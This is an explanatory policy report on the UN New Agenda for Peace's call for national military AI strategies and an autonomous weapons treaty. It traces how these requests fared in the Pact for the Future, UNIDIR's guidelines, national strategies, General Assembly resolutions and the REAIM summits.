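# The UN New Agenda for Peace and Its Call for National Strategies on Military AI

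## What the 2023 brief asks of states

*A New Agenda for Peace* is a policy brief on war, conflict prevention and disarmament by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He published it in July 2023 to inform the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders held in New York in September 2024. Most of its 35 pages deal with long-standing UN business such as nuclear weapons, peacekeeping and the Security Council. Paragraphs 75 and 76 cover artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. Guterres asked governments to write national strategies on the responsible use of AI, agree norms for its military uses, and conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline they are now missing.

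### Why the brief binds nobody

The brief is the ninth of eleven in the Our Common Agenda series. Member states had invited Guterres to send them recommendations before the Summit, and his staff consulted first, receiving written views from 33 states, three groups of states and ten regional and other organisations, as well as nearly 100 submissions from civil society. Governments did not negotiate the wording or vote on it. Guterres offers his proposals "for the consideration of Member States", and states have no legal duty to follow them. The brief's influence depends on how much of it states later adopt.

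Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*, counted twelve sets of proposals in five priority areas: preventing conflict between states, preventing conflict within them, peace operations, new technologies and domains of conflict, and the UN's own institutions. The technology area consists only of Action 11, which covers cyberspace, outer space, autonomous weapons, AI and biological risks in about three pages, with a paragraph or two and a few bullet points on each.

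### The terms

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, for any purpose, such as scheduling repairs, sifting intelligence or proposing targets. An autonomous weapon system is narrower: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), used almost the same definition in a joint appeal in October 2023 (UN News, 2023). UN texts usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

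Military AI and autonomous weapons are overlapping categories. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, while a radar-guided gun with fixed firing rules can be an autonomous weapon without using machine learning. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) covers the two debates separately in its 2024 survey, and UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 also distinguishes talks on autonomous weapons from talks on the wider security effects of military AI. Guterres's proposed treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, but his other requests are broader.

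International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It already applies to every weapon, including future ones, so the debate over autonomous weapons is about whether they need additional rules of their own. These could take the form of a political declaration, which states can abandon without breaking the law, or a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds only the states that join it.

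Guterres wants binding rules that ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The regulation might limit the targets a weapon may attack, or where and for how long it may operate. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which weapons to ban. Signatories of a pledge at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent would ban systems that cannot be used lawfully "and cannot be used with meaningful human control". Guterres's own sentence joins its conditions with the same awkward "and".

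### The treaty by 2026

Paragraph 75 warns that fully autonomous weapons could change warfare and strain existing law. Guterres calls machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" and says international law should prohibit them. In more legal language, he asks states to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument that bans lethal autonomous weapons which operate "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law, and that regulates "all other types" of autonomous weapon. No other request in the two paragraphs has a date. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated the 2026 deadline in their October 2023 appeal. In August 2026 they were still pressing states to open negotiations, which "must begin now", according to the appeal the ICRC published.

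The word "and" matters because a weapon can operate without human control or oversight and still be lawful to use. For example, some warships have a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires without waiting for an order. If the crew leaves it in automatic mode on the open sea with nobody at the console, no human controls or oversees the shots. A navy can still use the gun lawfully because it fires at missiles and there are hardly any civilians nearby. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that states have mostly deployed autonomous systems in such conditions so far, though he expects better sensors and machine learning to widen both the targets and the settings.

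If the ban covers only weapons that both lack human control and "cannot be used in compliance" with the law, the gun stays legal but regulated. If lacking human control is enough, the treaty outlaws the gun in that mode, and the navy has to put a sailor back at the console. Under the first reading, the gun would stay legal even if it were moved ashore. Firing it in a harbour under a civil flight path could well be unlawful, because it might hit an airliner, but the gun would still have a lawful use at sea and so would not meet the second condition.

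A treaty based on the narrow reading would largely restate existing duties, because humanitarian law already prohibits any use of a weapon that has no lawful use. It could, however, add a ban on building or selling such weapons. A treaty based on the wide reading would cover equipment that navies may regard as ordinary means of self-defence.

Guterres's own usage does not settle the matter. His moral judgement in paragraph 75 rests on human involvement alone, and at the launch he described the treaty as a ban on weapons "that function without human control" and did not mention humanitarian law. Parliamentarians understood him the same way. A text in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Outcomes of the 148th Assembly in Geneva* restates his call without the condition about humanitarian law. But in his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, which Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous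 Weapons Controls* covers, he used both conditions again and joined them with "and that", which if anything favours the narrow reading.

Guterres's joint appeals with Spoljaric set different limits. In their 2023 appeal, quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". By August 2026, they wanted a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Both limits would probably still allow a gun that shoots at missiles under fixed rules.

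### The requests on AI

The first of the three recommendations in paragraph 76 is about national strategies: "Urgently develop national strategies on responsible design, development and use of artificial intelligence". Guterres adds that these should be consistent with states' obligations under humanitarian and human rights law. The recommendation does not use the word "military". Its military sense comes from the heading, "Peace and security implications of artificial intelligence", and from the reference to humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

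The scope of these strategies is open to interpretation. The next recommendation specifies "military applications", so a reader could conclude that Guterres meant the strategies to be broader. At the launch he spoke of strategies "to mitigate the peace and security implications" of AI, which would cover police, intelligence services and dual-use products (civilian goods with military uses) as well as armies. A government with a general AI strategy and one sentence on the laws of war could therefore claim to have done what he asked, and nothing in the text would contradict that claim.

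The request for national strategies on military AI is urgent, but it has no deadline, template, reporting duty or review. It takes up one sentence of the brief, and governments have since decided the strategies' form and content themselves. Guterres gives more detail when he asks for national strategies to prevent violence. He describes their content, offers UN help in drafting them, asks for money to support them and proposes that the UN's Peacebuilding Commission mobilise political backing. On small arms, he wants states to set targets and measure progress.

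The second recommendation is for "norms, rules and principles" on the design, development and use of military AI. States would develop these through a multilateral process that includes industry, academia and civil society. Guterres named no forum, and UN resolutions and separate summits have since shared the work. The phrase is familiar from UN talks on cyberspace, where states agreed to be guided by norms of responsible behaviour. A few paragraphs earlier, Guterres calls for norms on outer space and then, "on that basis", negotiations on a treaty. He proposes no treaty negotiations to follow the norms on military AI, so he is asking for non-binding rules.

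The Secretary-General also wants a global framework to regulate and oversee the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. This concerns use by governments, such as a security service running software over travel or phone records to pick out suspects. He raises terrorists' own use of AI elsewhere in the brief.

The most ambitious idea in paragraph 76 is "the possible creation of a new global body" to reduce the peace and security risks of AI while spreading its benefits. Guterres suggests this outside the formal recommendations. He tells states to learn from three organisations, but does not choose among them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research but makes no rules. At the launch he announced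 an advisory body that would set out options by the end of 2023.

### What states kept in the Pact for the Future

The Summit's main product was the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as resolution 79/1. It is not a treaty either, and its commitments are political. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) overstates them when it describes governments as "obligated" to carry out parts of the annex on digital technology. Still, governments negotiated the Pact line by line and adopted it without a vote, so it shows which of Guterres's requests they were willing to accept. The table compares the brief with the final text, published in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024).

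| Request | Brief, July 2023 | Pact, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | Legally binding, with a banned tier and a regulated tier | "An instrument, without prejudging its nature"; no tiers |
| Date | 2026 | None |
| Forum | Not specified | Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva |
| Norms for military AI | Develop them through a multilateral process | "Continue to assess" risks and possible opportunities |
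| AI and counter-terrorism | Global framework for governments' own use | Address terrorists' misuse of new technologies |
| New global body | Possible, for peace and security risks | Scientific panel and global dialogue on AI |
| National AI strategies | Develop them "urgently" | None in the peace and security chapter |

The treaty request was weakened between May and July 2024. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), from 26 January, copied Guterres's sentence almost word for word but replaced the 2026 deadline with "without delay". The United Nations draft of 14 May restored the deadline and went further than the brief by proposing to ban weapons for lack of human control alone. By 17 July, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Rev.2* (2024) had dropped both the deadline and the words "legally binding", and instead asked states to "advance with urgency discussions".

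Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024) blames the weakening of the text on push-back from a few states, including Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, so it is a party to the dispute. The drafts show that the text grew weaker, but they do not record who asked for the changes.

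The final wording added almost nothing to what the negotiators in Geneva already had. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets, had agreed to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Ten months later, world leaders adopted the same formula and the same forum, which works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. They added a line recognising that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons, but this restates existing law.

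The request for norms on military AI was weakened more gradually. The January draft included a commitment to develop them, and the May draft included a plan for "robust mechanisms, such as norms, rules and principles". The July draft spoke of the need to "identify and address" risks, and in September states agreed only to continue assessing them. On counter-terrorism, the final text kept the reference to the threat from terrorists but left out the oversight Guterres had requested of the agencies that pursue them. The scientific panel and dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact. They are much more like the climate panel than the nuclear inspectorate. The Compact's chapter on AI links them to sustainable development and does not mention military uses.

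The peace and security chapter of the zero draft already lacked national AI strategies, so there is no sign that any government struck them out in the negotiations. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, whom IISD (2024) names as the co-facilitators of the process, started from that text, and the later drafts did not restore the strategies. States did accept national strategies for preventing violence, though governments were only to "consider developing them" voluntarily and according to national priorities. A similar line on AI would have committed them to little, but the Pact does not include one, so no state undertook in it to write a military AI strategy.

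## National strategies: what they contain and who has them

Guterres asked governments to write national strategies but didn't tell them what to include. The fullest attempt to fill that gap is the *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, published in October 2024 by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva. Yasmin Afina, who wrote the guidelines, quotes his request and writes that the scarcity of strategies covering defence is "at odds" with it. She reviewed existing strategies and consulted officials from all five of the UN's regional groups. UNIDIR promised a final version by the end of 2024, but eighteen months after that date it still called the guidelines a draft (UNIDIR 2026).

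A strategy on military AI is a plan rather than a law. Its main use is to assign responsibilities before the armed forces come to depend on a system. Suppose software that identifies vehicles in drone footage mistakes a grain lorry for a missile launcher, and a commander orders a strike. With a good strategy, the ministry already knows who tested the software, who approved it, who trained the officer reading the screen and who must investigate.

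### What UNIDIR wants in a strategy

The draft has 103 short guidelines, 37 on how to write and carry out a strategy and 66 on what it should contain. UNIDIR offers them as advice and expects states to start with an imperfect document and revise it.

A government first has to decide what the strategy covers. UNIDIR includes internal security as well as defence because countries separate the two differently, and counter-terrorism can belong to either. Coverage also depends on how the government defines AI. The Netherlands' 2023 defence strategy treats AI as one part of data science, since simpler techniques sometimes work better. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a report on a UNIDIR conference, gives the example of Goalkeeper, a Dutch anti-missile gun. It runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not count as AI, so a strategy limited to AI would leave it out.

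UNIDIR asks each state to survey existing ethical principles and explain how it will handle matters such as racial bias, fairness and explainability (whether a user can understand why a system produced a result). It does not prescribe principles of its own. The government should then write down the powers and limits of every public body involved and choose one agency to coordinate them, with deadlines and performance indicators.

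The main legal check on new weapons already exists. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. A single review before an AI weapon enters service is not enough, because each software update can change how the weapon behaves. An update that makes it better at recognising tanks might make it worse at recognising tractors. UNIDIR therefore recommends periodic reviews, along with monitoring that flags such changes.

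Tests should cover realistic conditions and rare cases, using data the developer did not train the model on. UNIDIR also advises caution about giving developers access to the test data, because they could tune a system to pass the test without making it more reliable in the field. When a ministry buys a system from abroad or off the shelf, it should run its own acceptance tests, since the maker did not design or train the product for local conditions. Operators and the officials who regulate the system need training in its limits and in the law.

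A large part of the guidelines concerns data, which the Dutch defence ministry estimates takes up about 80 per cent of the effort of getting an AI system to work. Under the guidelines, states should set rules for collecting, cleaning and updating data, and for using proxies, which are indirect indicators used in place of unavailable information. Intelligence work relies heavily on proxies. For example, analysts may use a phone's location as a proxy for its owner's, which is dangerous if the owner has lent the phone to someone else.

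The last two elements are oversight and international cooperation. UNIDIR wants a body with the money and authority to monitor progress, as well as audits, a record of incidents and regular revision of the strategy. It also encourages states to share good practice and the less sensitive parts of their testing. But it lets each government decide whether to publish its strategy, and suggests a public version alongside a fuller secret one.

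### The United Kingdom's strategy as a test case

The United Kingdom has both a strategy and detailed instructions for carrying it out. The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in 2022, two years before UNIDIR's draft. It followed this in November 2024 with a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). The table compares both documents and the ministry's related policies with UNIDIR's elements.

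| Element | What the UK has | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" | Present, very broad |
| Principles | Human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Present |
| Responsible offices | Unclear in 2022; a senior officer in each major organisation by 2025 | Vague, then present |
| Legal review | Duty to comply with national and international law; Article 36 also applies | Present |
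| Testing | Rules on assurance, quality, safety and security | Present, but part of the method is not public |
| Procurement | Preference for existing products with little adaptation | Vague on acceptance tests |
| Training | Skills for an "AI ready" ministry | Present as an aim |
| Data | Little clarity on data protection in the strategy | Vague |
| Oversight | Senior officers and an ethics panel | Internal; independent body missing |
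| International cooperation | Shaping global AI developments | Present as an aim |

The definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement issued with the strategy. JSP 936 sets out the principles, the legal duty and the rules on assurance as requirements for the ministry's own staff, which gives them more force than the strategy has.

The biggest change concerns who is responsible. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study commissioned by UNIDIR, compared the 2022 strategy with the draft guidelines and found that the strategy allocated roles poorly and described future actions more often than ways to carry them out. By 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report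 on responsible military AI*. Grantland and colleagues judged only the strategy, so their criticism is partly out of date. But in September 2024 the officers were "in the foothills of this journey", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), and staff were still writing guidance on what evidence of compliance teams should provide.

These officers belong to the organisations they oversee, which helps them get things done but means their oversight is not independent. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. For example, AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* lists the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, as unavailable to the general public.

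Procurement is the weakest match. The trade body ADS Group's summary, *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy overview 2022* (2022), notes that the ministry wants to use existing commercial AI with little or no adaptation. This is cheaper and faster than commissioning new software, but UNIDIR considers local acceptance tests most important for off-the-shelf products.

### How many states have one

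*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) identifies 95 general AI strategies published by the end of 2025 and 30 more in progress. Most say little or nothing about defence. In October 2024, UNIDIR found that only "a handful" had a section on security and defence, and that even fewer governments had written a separate strategy on the subject.

The latest count looks much higher. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026), which names no author, listed 54 of 73 countries as having a military AI strategy or policy on 9 June 2026. But its definition includes any official document or institution that indicates AI activity relevant to defence, even a general AI strategy with security implications. The sample is also skewed, because it consists of big military spenders, countries with large forces, middle powers and any other country with documented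 activity in defence AI, and leaves out the United States and China. So 54 is an upper estimate for the countries sampled and can't be generalised to the rest of the world. The other 19 countries may be more informative, since all have documented military AI activity but no policy that the tracker's compilers could find.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, maps defence AI policy in 45 countries. In *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*, MacKenzie reports that policymaking has risen sharply over two years and that close allies still lack common standards. This could cause trouble in a joint operation if, for example, one army's rules forbid it to act on targets proposed by another's software.

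### Five national positions

The United States has changed course since 2023, when the Biden administration drafted a political declaration asking states to make military AI "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". According to Grantland and colleagues, the Trump administration's Pentagon calls its approach "AI-first" and wants AI to assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* covers a strategy paper whose main measure of success is the time between capturing new data and producing a military effect. One of the strategy paper's six goals is to streamline approvals, and many of its planned measures are due by the end of December 2026.

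At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, China's position was that a lack of trust, caused largely by export controls, is the main obstacle to governing AI. China is training AI to coordinate drone swarms, and the state-owned company Norinco has shown an autonomous combat vehicle. Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature such systems are, or whether China has fielded them.

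Japan endorsed the American declaration of 2023. In July 2024 its defence ministry issued a basic policy on using AI, and in June 2025 it issued guidelines for AI in the research and development of defence equipment.

India works from a road map that a defence ministry task force drew up in 2018. It has identified more than a hundred defence projects that use AI. During its 2025 crisis with Pakistan, Indian forces reportedly used AI to combine sensor data and rank threats. Senior officers say commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions and that the military should test AI as rigorously as conventional weapons. The government prefers future rules that leave it free to set its own policy.

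The United Arab Emirates, a large arms importer, puts civilian uses such as health care and education first in its AI strategy. It works with foreign technology suppliers as partners, sharing intellectual property and developing knowledge jointly, instead of buying a product and adding safeguards afterwards. It deals with suppliers in rival blocs, provided they respect its sovereignty.

### What followed the brief, and what came before it

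Several of the best-known documents predate Guterres's policy brief of July 2023. India's task force dates from 2018, France's report on defence AI from 2019, the British strategy from June 2022 and the Dutch strategy from May 2023. In February 2023, the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series outside the UN, had also recognised national strategies as important in its Call to Action.

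France's defence AI agency, Japan's policy, JSP 936 and the current American plans came after the brief, but that does not show that the brief caused them. National strategies that credit Guterres's request are hard to find. In the cover note to JSP 936, the ministry cites the rapid advances in AI during 2023 and the need to maintain Britain's "military edge".

The request has had a clearer influence on UN advice. UNIDIR built its guidelines partly in response to it, and in 2025 made a national strategy the fourth of ten steps in a road map for governments. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, want each strategy to say which uses of AI the country will pursue or avoid, so that it does not react "ad hoc" to new technology. The remaining six national steps are:

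- setting up permanent oversight bodies and review processes
- adopting transparency and accountability measures
- improving data
- managing systems from design to retirement
- training personnel
- revising operational guidelines, including rules of engagement

On accountability, they recommend rules that make commanders as responsible for AI systems as they are for human subordinates.

Diplomats have repeated the call for national strategies less consistently. The REAIM Blueprint for Action of September 2024 stressed the importance of national strategies for responsible military AI. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, a global commission set up through the REAIM summits, also addresses national policy. Giacomo Persi Paoli, one of the commission's experts, said that it suggests plenty of actions states can take at home, according to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*. The summit text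 of REAIM (2026) recommends many components of a strategy, including risk assessments, legal reviews, audit trails and a national focal point such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but does not ask for a strategy itself. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 arranged informal talks for 2026, which SIPRI places among discussions that are still largely exploratory.

### Do strategies restrain anyone?

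Critics can point out that strategies are voluntary and that governments rarely enforce them. MacKenzie calls enforcement "the weak link", because most of the policies on the map are guidance or political signals rather than binding conditions for buying or deploying a system. His organisation campaigns for stronger AI policy, so it has an interest in making this argument, but Britain's experience supports him, since it took more than two years to get from the strategy to a directive that staff must follow.

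Many strategies are also plans for adopting AI faster. When ministers launched the British one, they promised to "rapidly modernise the UK's armed forces and secure our military edge" (Hansard, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, 2022). UNIDIR lists the ability to mobilise money and staff among the benefits of a strategy. A plan can speed up adoption and control it without contradiction, but the two aims compete for time and money. A government can publish a strategy that loosens its checks, so the number of strategies is a poor measure of how responsibly armed forces use AI.

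National strategies are also hard to compare because governments define defence and AI differently and keep parts of their plans secret. Supporters reply that partial information still helps. The 2026 REAIM text recommends sharing national policies and methods of legal review to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but Grantland and colleagues note that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it, and that the United States and China did not. If a navy announces that its guns fire automatically only at missiles, pilots from a neighbouring country have some idea of what to expect. But they still have to trust the announcement, because a published policy does not prove that crews follow it.

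The best argument for strategies is that states would need most of the same institutions and procedures to carry out a treaty. Under a ban on weapons with no lawful use, each government would have to examine a weapon to decide whether it has one. Under a limit on where or for how long a weapon may operate, engineers would have to build the limit in, commanders would have to put it in their orders, and investigators would need logs to find out whether anyone had broken it. Much of this would happen during procurement. SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as a mechanism through which states carry out their legal obligations and policy commitments, but only if they design it for that purpose. SIPRI also reports that many militaries are under pressure to buy AI faster.

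### Buying systems that the buyer cannot inspect

States that import their weapons find UNIDIR's advice hardest to follow. A seller may refuse to reveal its source code or training data, for commercial reasons or because its own government forbids it. The buyer can then test how the system behaves in a few hundred situations, but cannot examine why it behaves that way or find out which situations the developer left out. After a remote update, the buyer may have to repeat the tests. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, counts suppliers among the sources of risk, and UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes an exercise on which assurances matter most for different military capabilities.

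Even the United States has trouble controlling a supplier's product. Grantland and colleagues note that in early 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing its partnership with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

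A small importer has far less power over its suppliers. It can write testing rights, training and notice of updates into the contract, if the seller agrees. Singapore argues that importers also need their own experts, so that officials and commanders can judge a system's risks and benefits without relying on outside conclusions. The Emirati approach goes further, because engineers who help build a system learn how it works. But the projects the Emirati government cites are long, expensive collaborations on satellites, a deep space mission and a nuclear power programme. A country that wants a few dozen drones next year has little to offer a manufacturer in return for a role in building them.

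## International talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Guterres also asked states to develop norms for military AI through a multilateral process. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject 17 months later. It has since passed a second resolution and arranged three days of talks. In October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a third resolution. The process has not produced any norms. States have written more detailed texts outside the UN, but fewer states have signed up to them, and the United States and China both rejected the latest one.

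### The first resolution and the replies to it

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits in 2023, sponsored resolution 79/239. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. In it, states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including design, testing and combat (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and 6 states abstaining (UN, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

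The resolution's main practical effect was to have Guterres collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. He published the results in June 2025 as report A/80/78. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states and the rest from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. A similar exercise on autonomous weapons in 2024 drew replies from 73 states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin take the gap as a sign that governments have better developed positions on autonomous weapons, which is plausible after a decade of talks on them in Geneva. Fewer than one in six UN members contributed to the 2025 report, on which the later talks were based.

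The states that replied saw opportunities for greater speed, efficiency and precision, and for fewer errors than humans make. They expected AI to help with intelligence, cyber defence, logistics, training and peacekeeping, and some argued that it could better protect civilians.

The main risks they listed were:

- less time for decisions about targets
- loss of human control over the use of force
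- malicious use
- a wider technological gap between states
- miscalculation and unintended escalation

Many thought these risks were greatest where AI supports combat decisions. Speed appears as both a benefit and a danger. If software proposes fifty targets in the time analysts once needed to find one, the officer who approves them either slows the process or spends less time on each.

Many states wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. This makes sense because an army could use similar image-recognition software to find cracks in a helicopter blade or people in a trench, and only the second use raises questions about the law of targeting. They also wanted the rules to cover development and procurement, with clear limits on what each system may do.

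States named eleven priorities for further talks. Several concern law and ethics, such as compliance with humanitarian law, human dignity and autonomy in the use of force. Others are more practical, including shared definitions, data governance, help for countries with less expertise, and national regulation of companies. The list does not rank these priorities, and states could spend years on definitions alone.

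In his own recommendations, Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and encouraged regional measures to build confidence between armed forces. He also asked states to take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, a request similar to the one he made in 2023.

### The second resolution and the American reversal

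The Assembly responded by adopting resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

The United States had supported the first resolution but objected to the new one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning that the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and links the change in position to President Trump's goal of winning a race for dominance in AI. The resolution's only new step was to convene three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states, international organisations, academics, civil society and industry. Because it created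 no governance regime, the American objection makes more sense as a fear of where such talks might lead.

The resolution won a large majority partly because it required little. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored it, although both abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons the same day. The Assembly also passed a more specific text, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. By the UN's count, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, both co-sponsors of the general resolution on military AI, joined Russia and the United States in voting against the nuclear text.

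### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN meeting of their kind on military AI. The United States did not attend. Its absence was awkward because one of the systems discussed was the American Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts also described decision-support systems, which recommend courses of action to commanders.

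Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, and that errors in AI systems could cause unintended escalation and needless civilian deaths. Some raised the use of AI in nuclear command. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) contains the recommendations the campaign group made at the talks. Human rights law matters to this debate because it also applies outside armed conflict, for example when an army monitors its own population in peacetime.

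The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. One proposal between these was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. States would have to specify whether the pledge covered only the final decision to fire or also the earlier steps. If software selects which buildings an officer considers striking, it influences who dies even when the officer makes the final decision.

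Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants did not agree on which measures to adopt, but they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to give the First Committee a written factual summary of the exchanges, which would not commit governments to anything. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to think about next steps for the General Assembly.

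### What the General Assembly did in autumn 2026

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour. The draft provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. This goes further than a single informal meeting and is the closest the UN has come to the dedicated process that Guterres wanted. But states would not be negotiating rules, and they could take part for years without accepting any.

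Nguyen describes the resolution as adopted by the UN, which is premature after only a committee vote because the full Assembly votes separately. The Assembly's result is rarely a surprise. In 2025 the committee approved the resolution on military AI with 166 votes in favour, and the Assembly adopted it with 167. By 4 December 2026 the Assembly had also passed a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). China's foreign ministry used the occasion to criticise barriers in science and technology.

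UNIDIR opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in summer 2026 and scheduled the launch of a forum on military AI for 22 October. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all funded the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia had both voted against the 2025 resolution, so their objections to talks among governments evidently do not extend to all UN work on military AI. Research and discussion at an institute are easier to accept because they cannot create obligations unless states separately decide to adopt them.

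Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, was vague about what the forum would do, but the centre's plans for industry are clearer. It is consulting defence companies, software developers and investors on voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour, on the grounds that design decisions help determine whether a weapon is reliable and lawful to use. Guterres had wanted industry involved in the process from the start.

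### The summits and the Political Declaration

Most of the work outside the UN has taken place at the REAIM summits, held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse. The United States separately issued the final version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023.

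| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | More than 50 by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit text | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The summit texts became more practical as support for them fell. The Call to Action mostly stated shared concerns, while the 2026 text recommended specific safeguards. Some governments may have refused to support the later text because its recommendations were more demanding. American policy also changed between the second and third summits, and other states may have been less willing to accept limits that the largest military power had rejected. The figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

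The Political Declaration was the more detailed of the two 2023 texts. Its endorsers agreed to conduct legal reviews, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles, and build in safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are political commitments, and no outside body checks whether states keep them.

The declaration's current influence is doubtful. Guterres still listed it among the relevant initiatives in June 2025, and a change of government in Washington does not cancel other states' commitments. But the United States, which wrote the declaration, has since voted against the UN resolution, stayed away from Geneva and declined to sign the text in A Coruña. Endorsing states can no longer count on it to organise meetings to compare testing methods or discuss a breach.

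### Which forum should do the work

In A/80/78, Guterres recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could divide efforts and undermine more inclusive talks. The 85 countries at the A Coruña summit were fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. States that do not attend such a summit have no say in its text, which other governments may later treat as the accepted standard. Parallel meetings also strain small foreign ministries, where one diplomat may cover AI, cyberspace and nuclear weapons.

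Supporters of the summits reply that smaller groups move faster. The Hague summit published its text 22 months before the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. The summits have also contributed to the UN's work. The two governments that founded them sponsor the UN resolutions, and South Korea used a Security Council debate in September 2025 to launch the REAIM commission's report, *Responsible by Design*.

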